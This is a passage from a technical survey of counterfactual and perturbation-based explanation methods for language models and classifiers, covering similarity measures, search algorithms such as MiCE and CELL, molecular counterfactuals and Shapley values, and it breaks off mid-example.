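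Unlike the other operations, paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text, so if the output changes, the wording was responsible. The service *perturber* (2026) offers 68 ways of altering a text without changing its meaning to a human reader, including paraphrase, changes of register and translation into another language and back. All of them give the model different tokens. The most disruptive family is padding, such as stray spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at either end of the text, so some edits that no reader would notice affect the output more than a complete rewording.

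### LIME-LLM

LIME, a widely used method for explaining classifiers, deletes random subsets of a text's words and fits a linear formula that gives each word a weight, much as ContextCite does with sentences. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the linear formula but uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps with fluent text.

For each sentence, the method uses 20 different masks, and the infiller writes one new sentence per mask. It must copy the unmasked words exactly, so that any change in the output is due to the masked ones. Half of the new sentences are meant to keep the classifier's label, and the other half to change it. A fluent infiller tends to replace "terrible" with "poor" even when changing the label requires "great", so the instructions for the second half forbid synonyms for important words. When fitting the formula, the method gives more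 weight to new sentences that are more similar to the original.

Mihaila and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers with 50 sentences from each of three datasets, and compared the weights with the words human annotators had highlighted. The scores below give the probability that a highlighted word receives a higher weight than an unhighlighted one, so guessing would score 0.5. Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's internals, and LLiMe has a language model paraphrase whole sentences freely.

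| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on every dataset. Its improvement of 34 to 135 percent over LIME is less impressive than it looks, because LIME did worse than guessing on two of the datasets. Noise from broken text would move a score towards 0.5, so LIME's score of 0.255 must have a more systematic cause. The comparison with LLiMe is more informative, since both LLiMe and LIME-LLM use fluent text and differ mainly in how many words they may change at once. But LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 percent of the hate-speech sentences, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase them.

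The score also depends on the infiller. On film reviews, it fell from 0.681 to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.682. Agreement with human highlights shows that an explanation matches what people expect, so a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on odd cues would score badly. Mihaila and colleagues made such cases rarer by including only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. They have not tried the method on generative models. The method's main output is a weight for each word, though any filled-in sentence that changes the label is also a counterfactual.

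### An inserted "not" and a full paraphrase

A search needs a measure of similarity to determine which of two changed prompts is closer to the original. Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "The patient should take aspirin before surgery". Inserting "not" after "should" reverses the meaning, while rewriting the sentence as "She ought to have aspirin ahead of her operation" changes almost every word but keeps the meaning.

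Word-level edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The distance is 1 for the "not" edit and 8 for the paraphrase. The paraphrase keeps "aspirin" but needs four substitutions for the four words before it, plus two substitutions and two insertions to turn "before surgery" into "ahead of her operation".

Luss and colleagues count infilled fragments, which gives different numbers. If the sentence is split into the phrases "the patient", "should take", "aspirin" and "before surgery", inserting "not" takes one infill and the paraphrase takes three. If the whole sentence is one fragment, each edit takes one infill.

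N-gram overlap compares runs of $n$ consecutive words. One form of the measure divides the number of runs that the two texts share by the number that occur in either. With $n = 2$, the original has six runs and the version with "not" has seven. They share five of the eight different pairs, so the overlap is 5/8, or about 0.63. The paraphrase shares no pairs with the original and scores 0.

Word Mover's Distance takes account of synonyms. It represents each word by an embedding, spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over the words of each text, and finds the cheapest way to move the weight from one text to the other. With $c(i,j)$ for the distance between word $i$ of the first text and word $j$ of the second, and $T_{ij}$ for the weight moved between them, the distance for texts of $n$ and $m$ words is

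$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(i,j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \;\; \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}.$$

Inserting "not" into a seven-word sentence moves only an eighth of the weight, because the other words keep the rest. If the average distance from those words to "not" is 1.2 (an invented figure), the result is 0.15. The paraphrase moves eight-ninths of the weight, so even if synonyms are only 0.5 apart, the result is 0.44. The measure also ignores word order, so the distance between "the nurse thanked the surgeon" and "the surgeon thanked the nurse" is zero. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) uses distances from the same family to give more weight to altered prompts that are closer to the original.

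| Measure | "not" inserted | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 1 | 8 |
| Infilled phrases | 1 | 3 |
| Overlap of word pairs (1 = identical) | 0.63 | 0 |
| Word Mover's Distance | 0.15 | 0.44 |

By all four measures, the reversal is closer to the original than the paraphrase is. Someone who asks why the model wrote a note prescribing aspirin would therefore learn that it would not have done so if the prompt had forbidden aspirin. This explanation is valid and minimal but uninformative. A change in the note after the paraphrase would be far more revealing, but a search for the smallest distance would reach the paraphrase last.

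### What embeddings treat as similar

Embeddings of whole texts are supposed to capture meaning, so they might be expected to do better. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when they point in the same direction. For $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ it is 24/25, or 0.96.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost equivalent to the original. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original, and the ninth scored the two equally. One model gave the negation a similarity of 0.94 and the near-equivalent sentence 0.82. Negating a long sentence can change its embedding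 even less. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may" to "may very well" in a sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

The embeddings did better over a whole dataset. Cao found that in 77 percent of cases, they put two sentences that people had rated as very similar closer together than a sentence and its negation. For pairs that people had rated as roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time.

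Frias (2026) suggests in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that similarity measures place a reversed instruction closer to the original than a restatement because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but change nearly all the words when they restate it. In his examples, a reversal shared about 72 percent of its words with the original and a restatement about 6 percent, and the reversal was closer in all 180 cases. When Frias compared reversals and restatements that shared equally many words with the original, the reversal was further away in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best embedding models could usually tell total reversals from paraphrases with equally high overlap, scoring 0.79 to 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5.

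The embeddings were therefore sensitive to both meaning and wording, but wording had the larger effect in ordinary edits. Frias's test set is small, with ten pairs for each combination of conditions, and one person labelled it. He also examined a working system that was meant to reject rewritten instructions if their cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug", which had a similarity of 0.96.

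Edit distance needs no training data, but an embedding model learns from examples of texts that belong together, and its cosines reflect what counted as similar in those examples. Cao points out that the standard rating scale for similar sentences depends mostly on topic, and that the main benchmarks for embeddings favour tasks such as retrieval, where a document and its negation are about equally relevant to a search. For sentences that people had rated as unrelated, most models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family gave 0.6 to 1, so a distance limit set with one model can't be carried over to another. Cao made embeddings more sensitive to negation without retraining the model, by giving more weight to some dimensions, which shows that the embeddings already contained information about negation that the standard cosine underweighted.

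### Human judgements of closeness

These measures don't match human judgments very well, and they conflict with each other. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) uses three methods to rewrite sentences from the US central bank so that a classifier labels the bank's policy stance differently. The method that masks influential words and fills in replacements had the smallest edit distance but the largest embedding distance.

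Human raters found texts with fewer edits more fluent. The correlation between edit distance and fluency was −0.21 for ordinary readers and −0.56 for central bank employees, who rated only a small subset. Embedding distance did not correlate significantly with fluency, and none of the measures correlated significantly with the employees' plausibility ratings. The employees noticed that some rewrites with few edits used financial terms incorrectly.

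Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, asked a human annotator to rate how strongly each of 96 edits to a question should affect its answer. These ratings had a correlation of −0.10 with cosine distance, 0.07 with the change in the text's average log-probability, and 0.89 with the ratings of a language model that received the question and the rating guidelines. The model could recognise, for example, that calling bacon a vegetable changes the meaning greatly but may be irrelevant to the question.

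However, such a judge would be a poor distance measure for a counterfactual search. It rates an edit by whether the answer ought to change, so edits that ought to have no effect would count as small. The search would then favour edits that change the model's output when they shouldn't. This is useful for finding errors, but it would hide the ordinary reasons for an output.

### Lewis and the closest world

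When Wachter and colleagues linked the smallest change to the "closest possible world", they were borrowing from the philosopher David Lewis. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world where both A and C hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C doesn't. (It is also true, trivially, if A is impossible.)

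One counterfactual claim is that if Maria had been a surgeon, the letter would have praised her skill first. The changed prompt could describe her as "a surgeon who comforts dying patients" or "a surgeon who transplants kidneys". The first is closer to the original prompt in wording, but the second may be closer to how things would have been, since surgeons spend much of their time operating. If the letter begins by praising her kindness with the first prompt and her skill with the second, the claim is false when the first prompt counts as closer and true when the second does.

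Critics have long objected that Lewis's theory doesn't supply a single ordering of possible worlds by similarity. W. V. Quine had asked what Caesar would have done if he had commanded the troops in Korea. He might have used the atom bomb if we hold the weapons of the war fixed, or catapults if we hold his knowledge fixed. Lewis accepted that similarity is vague and that context decides which features matter.

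Kit Fine raised a harder case in 1975, in which Nixon presses the nuclear button. A world where the mechanism fails and no war follows resembles ours far more than one destroyed by war, so Lewis's theory seems to imply, wrongly, that there would have been no war if Nixon had pressed it. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, and similarity in particular facts after the event matters little or not at all. But he chose this ranking to give the right verdicts about such cases, so it can't settle a case where people disagree about the verdict.

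For a language model, researchers can at least write down the set of possible prompts and the distance between them. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) adapts Lewis's framework to neural networks by defining a set of cases and a distance over them, and notes that researchers can try different versions of these for the same network. A counterfactual explanation is therefore incomplete unless it says how distance was measured, because the smallest change to a prompt could be introducing "not", "surgeon" or a whole new clause, depending on the measure.

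Closeness should also be required only of the input. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes the Gumbel method's bias towards reproducing the original text as suitable for some purposes but undesirable for counterfactual explanations, which look for a similar input with a dissimilar output.

### Molecules

In chemistry, fragments are physical parts, such as a ring of carbon atoms or a group containing nitrogen. Replacing one produces another molecule, which a chemist may be able to make and test. Chemical language models read molecules as strings of text, usually in a notation called SMILES, where ethanol can be written "CCO" or "OCC". These strings are two character edits apart, but the distance between the molecules is zero, so one is a perfect paraphrase of the other. Models may still give different predictions for them. *SAT* (Kang, Pyeon and Jung, 2026)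 avoids this by deriving the tokens from the molecule's structure, and it produced identical token sequences from 20 notations of each molecule tested.

Chemists usually compare molecules by their fingerprints, which are lists of bits that record whether certain small structures are present. The Tanimoto similarity is the number of bits set to 1 in both fingerprints divided by the number set to 1 in at least one. Take these two:

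$$A = 11010110, \qquad B = 10011100$$

$A$ has five bits set and $B$ has four. Three are set in both and six in at least one, so the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. This is the same formula as for the overlap of word pairs, and it has a similar weakness. A fingerprint that records only whether small structures are present may not distinguish long carbon chains of different lengths.

*Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules* (Wellawatte, Seshadri and White, 2021) proposed MMACE, a method that searches for counterfactuals by editing strings. It inserts, deletes or replaces symbols in SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule. The model being explained then makes a prediction for each new molecule. Molecules that are highly similar to the original but receive a different prediction serve as counterfactuals. Because the method needs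 only predictions, it works with any type of model.

In *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025) confine the changes to one part of the molecule. They use an attribution method to find the 20 percent of atoms that matter most to the prediction, then remove those atoms and keep the rest of the molecule, along with the points where the removed part was attached. A generator then proposes new fragments for the gap. The generator is either CReM, which looks up fragments that occur in the same surroundings in a database of known compounds, or DiffLinker, a neural network that builds the replacement atoms in three-dimensional space.

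The standard alternative is to set the features of the masked atoms to zero, but this leaves the shape of the molecule visible. To measure the effect, Janisiów and colleagues took pairs of molecules with a common part and masked everything else. If the mask hid everything, a solubility model would predict the same value for both molecules in a pair. For molecules joined to the common part at one point, the average difference was 2.81 without masking, 2.08 with zeroed features and 1.68 with CReM. Much of the difference remained even with CReM, which also failed to produce valid molecules for 12 percent of the pairs.

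The evaluation uses five metrics. Two measure validity, the share of molecules that change the predicted class, one before filtering and one after. The table omits the validity after filtering because it is 1 for every method that can discard its failures. The other three are Tanimoto similarity to the original molecule, diversity among the counterfactuals, and a score for how hard the molecules would be to make, where lower is easier. The figures are for a model that predicts whether a drug blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can disturb the heartbeat.

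| Method | Validity before filtering | Similarity | Diversity | Difficulty of synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest real molecule with the other label | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 3.14 |
| MMACE | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 3.69 |
| Counterfactual masking, CReM | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 3.10 |
| Counterfactual masking, DiffLinker | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 3.63 |

MMACE produces the molecules closest to the original, but some are strange, such as one with a triple bond inside a ring. CReM produces molecules that differ more from the original but are easier to make. In one case it replaced a positively charged nitrogen group, a common feature of drugs that block hERG, with neutral groups, which is a change a chemist can use. The loan counterfactuals had the same conflict between closeness and plausibility.

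In this work, the explained model predicts a property and returns a number or a class, like the lender's model. Counterfactual masking uses a generator only to supply fragments and doesn't explain why it prefers one fragment to another. Kang and colleagues study a language model trained on molecules, but they explain its predictions of properties such as solubility. They estimate each fragment's contribution by removing it in combination with others, then check the results against measured differences between real molecules that differ in one part, a laboratory comparison that has no equivalent for text. Their method had the highest correlation with the measurements on six of eight tasks, compared with models trained to fill in masked tokens.

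No one seems to have published a counterfactual explanation of the likelihoods that chemical or protein language models assign to sequences. Protein researchers often compare a sequence's likelihood before and after a mutation, but they do so to predict the mutation's effect on the protein. The same comparison could explain the model, using the formulas for fixed text. Molecules would need one more step, because a model may give different probabilities to "CCO" and "OCC", which both represent ethanol. A difference in likelihood between two strings could therefore come from the notation instead of the chemistry.

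## Searching for the smallest substitution

A search for the closest changed prompt has a very large number of candidates. A 30-word prompt contains 30 single words, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and more than a billion nonempty sets of words in all ($2^{30} - 1$). If an infiller offers ten replacements for each word, every set of $k$ words yields $10^k$ different prompts. Because responses to the same prompt vary, the model has to answer each one several times, say ten.

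| Words replaced | Sets of words | Changed prompts | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 435 | 43,500 | 435,000 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 4.06 million | 40.6 million |
| 4 | 27,405 | 274 million | 2.74 billion |
| 5 | 142,506 | 14.3 billion | 143 billion |

At one response per second, testing all the pairs would take five days and testing all the triples about 15 months. Larger fragments reduce the work but make the explanation vaguer. A prompt divided into 15 two-word fragments has only 105 pairs of fragments, and ten replacements for each fragment give 10,500 prompts.

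### Testing every set, smallest first

Exhaustive search tests every edit to one fragment, then every edit to two, and so on until an edit works. If distance is the number of fragments replaced, the result is minimal because the search has already ruled out everything smaller. For another distance, such as one based on embeddings, the search would have to test candidates in order of that distance. The result is guaranteed to be minimal only among the replacements the infiller generated, and only if every test gave the right answer. PCE-1 comes close to this approach, with underscores as the only replacement, but its time limit can end the search early.

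*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* also tries explanations of increasing size, but it does not test every combination. Its algorithm begins with single tokens. If replacing one token changes the prediction, that token is an explanation, and the algorithm does not extend it. Otherwise the algorithm takes the most promising set so far, adds each remaining token to it in turn, and tests the results. A program of 300 tokens has 44,850 pairs, and extending one token tests only 299 of them. The algorithm can therefore miss a pair of tokens that matter together if neither looks promising alone.

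The classifiers in that work reviewed proposed code changes at Facebook. One of them predicted that a change would slow the software down, and the explanation was that the classifier would not have predicted this if the programmer had called a function named "genSimple" instead of "genHandle". Three engineers and researchers looked at 30 such predictions with their explanations. They found 25 of the explanations useful, and correctly judged whether the classifier was right in 26 cases. They often recognized a wrong prediction because its explanation made no sense.

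The search did not always find a small explanation. For a separate comparison with experts' reasons, the researchers sampled 30 code changes and kept the 11 with an explanation of at most five tokens. Deleting tokens, as Martens and Provost did with words on web pages, produced explanations for only seven of these 11. This result probably exaggerates the advantage of replacement over deletion, because the sample excluded cases where replacement had failed. Searches took between 30 seconds and ten minutes, depending on the size of the code change.

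Lutnik (2024), in *Characterizing Counterfactual Explanation Search Spaces*, compared several shortcuts with an exhaustive search, using classifiers that look for security flaws in C++ code. A greedy search was the fastest to find a first counterfactual, followed by a search that used the classifier's gradients to choose which tokens to change, and then a genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. Exhaustive search was the slowest. However, the gradient-based search found nothing in 90 percent of its runs, and its time per counterfactual was 14 times slower than that of exhaustive search. The classifiers were right at most 68.78 percent of the time, so these rankings may not hold for better ones.

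### Gradients and user-set constraints

Gradients worked much better in MiCE, a method for text classifiers that Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) proposed in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*. A token's gradient measures how strongly a small change to its embedding would affect the classifier's score for a label. MiCE masks the tokens with the largest gradients, and an editor, a version of the language model T5, fills the gaps. Ross and colleagues first fine-tune the editor on texts with their labels in front, so that it learns to write text that fits a given label. To explain why the classifier labels a film review positive, they give the editor the masked review with the label "negative".

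MiCE decides how much to mask by doing a binary search between 0 and 55 percent of the tokens. It starts in the middle, at 27.5 percent, then tries a smaller share if an edit has flipped the label and a larger one if none has. Four steps narrow the range to about 3.4 percentage points, or eight tokens in a typical review of 230. At each step the editor writes 15 versions. If no version flips the label, MiCE keeps the three that came closest and edits them again, for up to three rounds. That makes as many as 420 candidates, and an edit takes about 15 seconds on average.

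MiCE flipped the label of every film review in the test, 99.2 percent of newsgroup posts and 91.5 percent of reading-comprehension questions. On average, the edits changed 17, 26 and 33 percent of the words, respectively. When the infiller had no labels to guide it, the figure for film reviews rose to 37 percent, so the size of the "smallest" edit depended heavily on the infiller. The edits also differed from people's edits. To reverse the sentiment of 76 reviews, people changed 15 percent of the words and MiCE changed 18 percent, but MiCE's edits covered only about 30 percent of the tokens that people had changed.

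Some edits were very small because the editor can restore the original words in most of the gaps. For one review, the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative when the rating was changed from 7/10 to 4/10, even though the text still praised the film. Ross and colleagues looked at the 902 reviews with the smallest edits and found that ratings were among the tokens MiCE replaced most often relative to their frequency, so the classifier evidently relied on them.

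MiCE doesn't guarantee minimal edits. Its binary search assumes that if masking some share of the tokens isn't enough, masking less won't be either, and at each share it considers only the tokens with the largest gradients. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that finding strictly minimal edits would take too much computation, and they leave finding even irreducible edits to future work.

MiCE's editor is also trained in advance, so a user can't simply ask for a different kind of closeness. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, let the user choose the distance, the confidence the classifier must have in the new label, and the computing budget. Their method, TCE-Search, changes, inserts or deletes one word at a time and discards texts that a language model finds much less likely than the original. It needs no gradients.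 To decide which text $t$ to develop next, it picks the one with the lowest value of

$$(1 - w)\, d(x, t) + w \max\!\left(0, \frac{\tau - p(t)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of the target label and $\tau$ is the required confidence. The second term measures how far the text still is from flipping the label. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.5, that one text has a distance of 0.3 and a target probability of 0.45, and that another has a distance of 0.1 and a probability of 0.30. The second terms are 0.1 and 0.4. With $w = 1$ only these count, and the search develops the first text. With $w = 0.25$ the totals are 0.25 and 0.175, and it develops the second.

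TCE-Search starts with $w = 1$ to find valid text quickly, then halves $w$ on each later pass to find closer text. It keeps the closest valid text found so far, so the user can stop it at any time. TCE-Search is a variant of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* guarantees the shortest path if its estimate of the remaining distance is never too high. TCE-Search instead uses a gap in confidence, which is not an estimate of distance, so the guarantee does not apply.

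Gilo and Markovitch's TCE-Search found closer texts than MiCE did on all four of their review and tweet datasets when closeness was measured by embeddings or by sentence structure. The results were mixed when it was measured by word edits. On Yelp reviews of up to 256 words, TCE-Search's edit distance was 0.56 of the length of the text, compared with 0.27 for MiCE, even though TCE-Search was allowed about twice as many computationally heavy model calls (2,000 against roughly 1,080). Changing one word at a time seems to suit short texts better than long ones.

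### CELL and m-CELL

These methods explain classifiers. MiCE needs the gradients of the model it explains, and TCE-Search needs the probability of a target label. A text generator has no labels, and many commercial interfaces return only text. Luss and colleagues designed CELL for this situation. It aims to find the closest prompt that the infiller can produce and whose response passes the threshold. The user chooses the score, and the options include the contradiction score and a score for a fall in helpfulness, which the software calls preference.

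The other two scores don't fit summaries well, so a third score adds prompt similarity, weighted 0.2, to response dissimilarity, weighted 0.8. It is the only one of the three that favours small edits. Both parts use BLEU, an automatic measure of word overlap. If the two prompts have a similarity of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the prompts contribute 0.18, so the dissimilarity of the summaries must be at least 0.4.

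The simpler of the two search algorithms is m-CELL, where the m stands for "myopic". It is a greedy search:

1. Split the prompt into fragments of one or more consecutive words, and record the model's response.
2. Mask one fragment, let the infiller fill the gap, run the new prompt through the model and score the response. Do this for every fragment in turn.
3. If the best score reaches the threshold, return that prompt.
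4. Otherwise keep the best edit, and repeat step 2 on the fragments that are still unchanged.

With $n$ fragments, the first round takes $n$ model calls, the second $n - 1$, and so on, up to a total of $n(n+1)/2$ if the search has to change every fragment. The table is based on one filling per fragment in each round.

| Words per fragment | Calls in the first round, 30-word prompt | Most calls in total, 30-word prompt | Calls in the first round, 1,200-word prompt |
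|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 465 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 15 | 120 | 600 |
| 3 | 10 | 55 | 400 |

This takes far less computation than trying a billion sets of words, but long prompts still require a lot. In *ICX360*, a paper on IBM's software for explaining language models, Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) call m-CELL efficient for short prompts but prohibitive for long contexts.

The budgeted algorithm, called simply CELL, handles long prompts without testing every fragment. It starts from several seeds, which are prompts that already contain an edit. Some seeds are new edits to the original prompt, and others build on the best edits so far. The algorithm samples further edits around the seeds, drops the weaker half, and repeats the process with the rest. This kind of halving usually divides the budget evenly among the rounds, so the remaining seeds get more calls each. With eight seeds and 24 calls,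 for example, each seed would get one call in the first round, the best four would get two each in the second, and the best two would get four each in the third.

IBM's *API reference* lists a default budget of 100 queries for the released version. New edits fall within five fragments of an earlier one, and another setting determines how much of the search goes to improving known edits instead of trying new ones. The search can miss the edit that matters if it is in a part of a long document that no seed touches.

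Both algorithms build each new edit on a prompt they have already changed, so it matters which response they compare the new one with. As Wei and colleagues describe them, they always compare it with the response to the original prompt. This is the right choice, because if they used the response to the previous version, a new response could pass the threshold by contradicting an intermediate answer while agreeing with the original. The search could also miss a large change that built up over several small steps.

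### What the scores accept

Luss and colleagues report that both algorithms are effective on tasks such as open-ended text generation and automated red teaming, in which software looks for prompts that make a model misbehave. But a search that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one will also favor prompts that the scorer overrates, so a success rate based on the same scorer is likely to be somewhat too high.

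IBM's worked examples for the software show what can go wrong with the scores. In *CELL Quick Start*, a small model answers "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" with "Airline". The search changes "way" to "price", and the answer becomes "$1,099". According to the accompanying text, the new response contradicts the original one, but the two answer different questions and could both be true. The example uses another of the software's scores, which compares each response with the original prompt, not with the other response. "$1,099" is an odd reply to a question about the best way to travel, and the scorer labelled that a contradiction.

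The preference score can also give strange results. In IBM's *CELL for Natural Language Generation*, a larger model is asked for the most popular activities for children of elementary school age, and it lists playing, reading, drawing, sports and educational games. The search changes "activities" to "books", and the model lists "Harry Potter" and other titles. The scorer rated these titles as the better answer to the original question, and this rise in preference counted as a contrast. A reader would learn that the model names books when asked for books, and could wrongly conclude that book titles are a better answer to a question about activities.

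### Why the answer need not be the closest

CELL's stated problem is to minimise distance, but its algorithms rank candidates by score and stop as soon as one passes the threshold. They keep the distance small only indirectly, by making few edits before they stop.

m-CELL is guaranteed to change the fewest possible fragments only if an edit to a single fragment passes in the first round. The New York prompt has seven two-word fragments, and m-CELL found "price" after seven model calls, which is one full round. From the second round on, the guarantee no longer holds, because m-CELL tests only pairs that include its first choice. Even in the first round, it picks the edit with the highest score, which may be further from the original in meaning than another edit that also passed.

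The budgeted algorithm can make unnecessary edits even on short prompts. For the New York question, it took ten calls and arrived at the same prompt as m-CELL, but it listed two edits, one of which replaced "to Los" with "to Los". If distance is the number of times the search has filled a gap, this prompt is at distance 2 for the budgeted algorithm and distance 1 for m-CELL, although the text is identical. For the question about children's activities, both runs of the budgeted algorithm in IBM's examples changed the subject of the question and also shortened "What are" to "are". The missing "What" is probably irrelevant, but neither run tested whether it was.

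### Pruning

A pruning step would check whether each edit in the explanation is necessary. It would restore the original text of one fragment and run the prompt again. If the shift still reached the threshold, the edit was unnecessary and the fragment would keep its original wording. The step would then move on to the next edit, and end when it couldn't restore any more fragments. It would remove the edit from "to Los" to "to Los" without a model call, because the two texts are identical. IBM's reference lists no option for pruning. Its "input reduction" option instead deletes words from the prompt until the response changes.

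Suppose a request for a letter describes "Maria, a nurse who comforts dying patients". A search may change "Maria" to "Martin", "nurse" to "surgeon", "comforts" to "operates on", and "dying" to "wealthy", in any combination. The table gives invented figures for how much each combination reduces the share of letters that praise kindness first. The threshold is 0.30.

| One edit | Shift | Two edits | Shift | Three or four edits | Shift |
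|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| name | 0.08 | name, job | 0.18 | name, job, verb | 0.49 |
| job | 0.12 | name, verb | 0.15 | name, job, dying | 0.33 |
| verb | 0.10 | name, dying | 0.27 | name, verb, dying | 0.31 |
| dying | 0.20 | job, verb | 0.45 | job, verb, dying | 0.52 |
| | | job, dying | 0.25 | all four | 0.56 |
| | | verb, dying | 0.24 | | |

The job and the verb interact. A surgeon who comforts patients or a nurse who operates on them still gets a letter about kindness in most cases, but a surgeon who operates on them often doesn't. Together the two edits shift the share of letters about kindness by 0.45, about twice the sum of their separate effects. No single edit passes, and this is the only pair that does, so it is the minimal explanation by number of edits.

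Suppose that a budgeted search returns all four edits. If pruning restores the name first, the shift is 0.52. Restoring the job or the verb next would bring the shift below the threshold, but restoring "dying" leaves it at 0.45, which passes. The job and the verb remain, and they are the minimal explanation. If pruning restores the verb first, the shift falls to 0.33, which still passes, but restoring any other fragment after that fails. Pruning then ends with three edits (the name, the job and "dying"). Both results are irreducible, but only the pair is minimal. A sensible rule is to restore whichever fragment leaves the largest shift. Here the rule restores the name and then "dying", which gives the minimal pair, but it doesn't always find the smallest set.

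m-CELL ends with the same three edits, and pruning can't improve on them. In the first round it keeps "wealthy", which has the highest score of the four. In the second it adds "Martin", for a shift of 0.27, and in the third "surgeon", for 0.33. It never tests the job and the verb together without "wealthy". Pruning only removes edits, so it can't reach a pair that includes the verb from a set that doesn't.

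In the table, an additional edit always increases the shift, so restoring one fragment at a time is enough to guarantee irreducibility. It isn't enough when edits can cancel each other out. Suppose three edits each reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question. Any one edit changes the answer, two cancel out, and all three change it again. Restoring any one of the three fragments brings back the original answer, so the pruning step would keep all three edits, although one would be enough. Ruling this out requires testing every smaller combination of the edits, which takes two tests for an explanation with two edits, 6 for three and 30 for five. Testing the smallest combinations first also finds the smallest explanation within the returned set, regardless of the order in which the search made the edits.

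When responses are sampled, each of these tests needs enough new responses to tell a real shift from chance. At ten responses per prompt, a shift of 0.33 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.27, so pruning could remove a necessary edit or keep an unnecessary one. Testing all 30 smaller combinations of five edits with 100 responses each takes 3,000 responses, as many as the first row of the exhaustive search.

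## Whether the explanation describes the model or the data

A search can end with an edit that works and still leave it unclear whether that edit describes the model or the human text behind the search tools. The same question came up earlier for Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its features. To work out what one feature contributes, the calculation has to treat others as absent, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of doing so in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

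The interventional method draws values for the absent features without regard to the known ones, while the observational method draws values that usually accompany the known ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's score is a person's waist size in standard deviations above the average, and that the model does not use body mass index (BMI). Waist size and BMI have a correlation of 0.8, and the person is one standard deviation above average on both, so the score is 1. Interventional Shapley values assign 1 to waist size and 0 to BMI.

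Under the observational approach, someone who knows only the BMI expects a score of 0.8. If BMI comes first, BMI gets 0.8 and waist size gets the remaining 0.2. If waist size comes first, it gets the full 1 and BMI gets 0. Shapley values average over the two orders, which gives BMI 0.4 and waist size 0.6.

Chen and colleagues found this in real data. They trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational values attributed part of the prediction to BMI, which the model did not use. Critics object to this, but also to interventional values, because computing them requires running the model on combinations of features that no real person could have. Chen and colleagues reply that neither approach is wrong and that the choice depends on what the explanation is for.

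They give credit as an example of a use that calls for interventional values, because an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature that the lender's model ignores. They trained a model on data from a lending site to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and changed as many as ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking used interventional values.

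In the other example, from biology, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, so a gene that matters can end up with no weight. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory wants to learn about the disease, not the particular regression.

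Chen and colleagues recommend explanations that are true to the model for most uses of explainable AI. People may also find these explanations easier to follow. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws each absent feature independently, which produces even more unrealistic inputs than the usual interventional method.

### A nurse who transplants kidneys

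Counterfactual explanations raise the same choice between describing the model and describing the data whenever the search is limited to plausible prompts. For example, a prompt might request a letter about "Maria, a nurse who comforts patients", where fragment A is her job ("a nurse") and fragment B is her work ("who comforts patients"). Suppose the model responds only to B, and someone has counted how often each pairing of job and work occurs in a large collection of biographies (all figures are invented).

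| Description of Maria | Letters that praise kindness first | Occurrences of the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| a nurse who comforts patients | 90% | 400 |
| a surgeon who comforts patients | 90% | 60 |
| a nurse who transplants kidneys | 40% | 1 |
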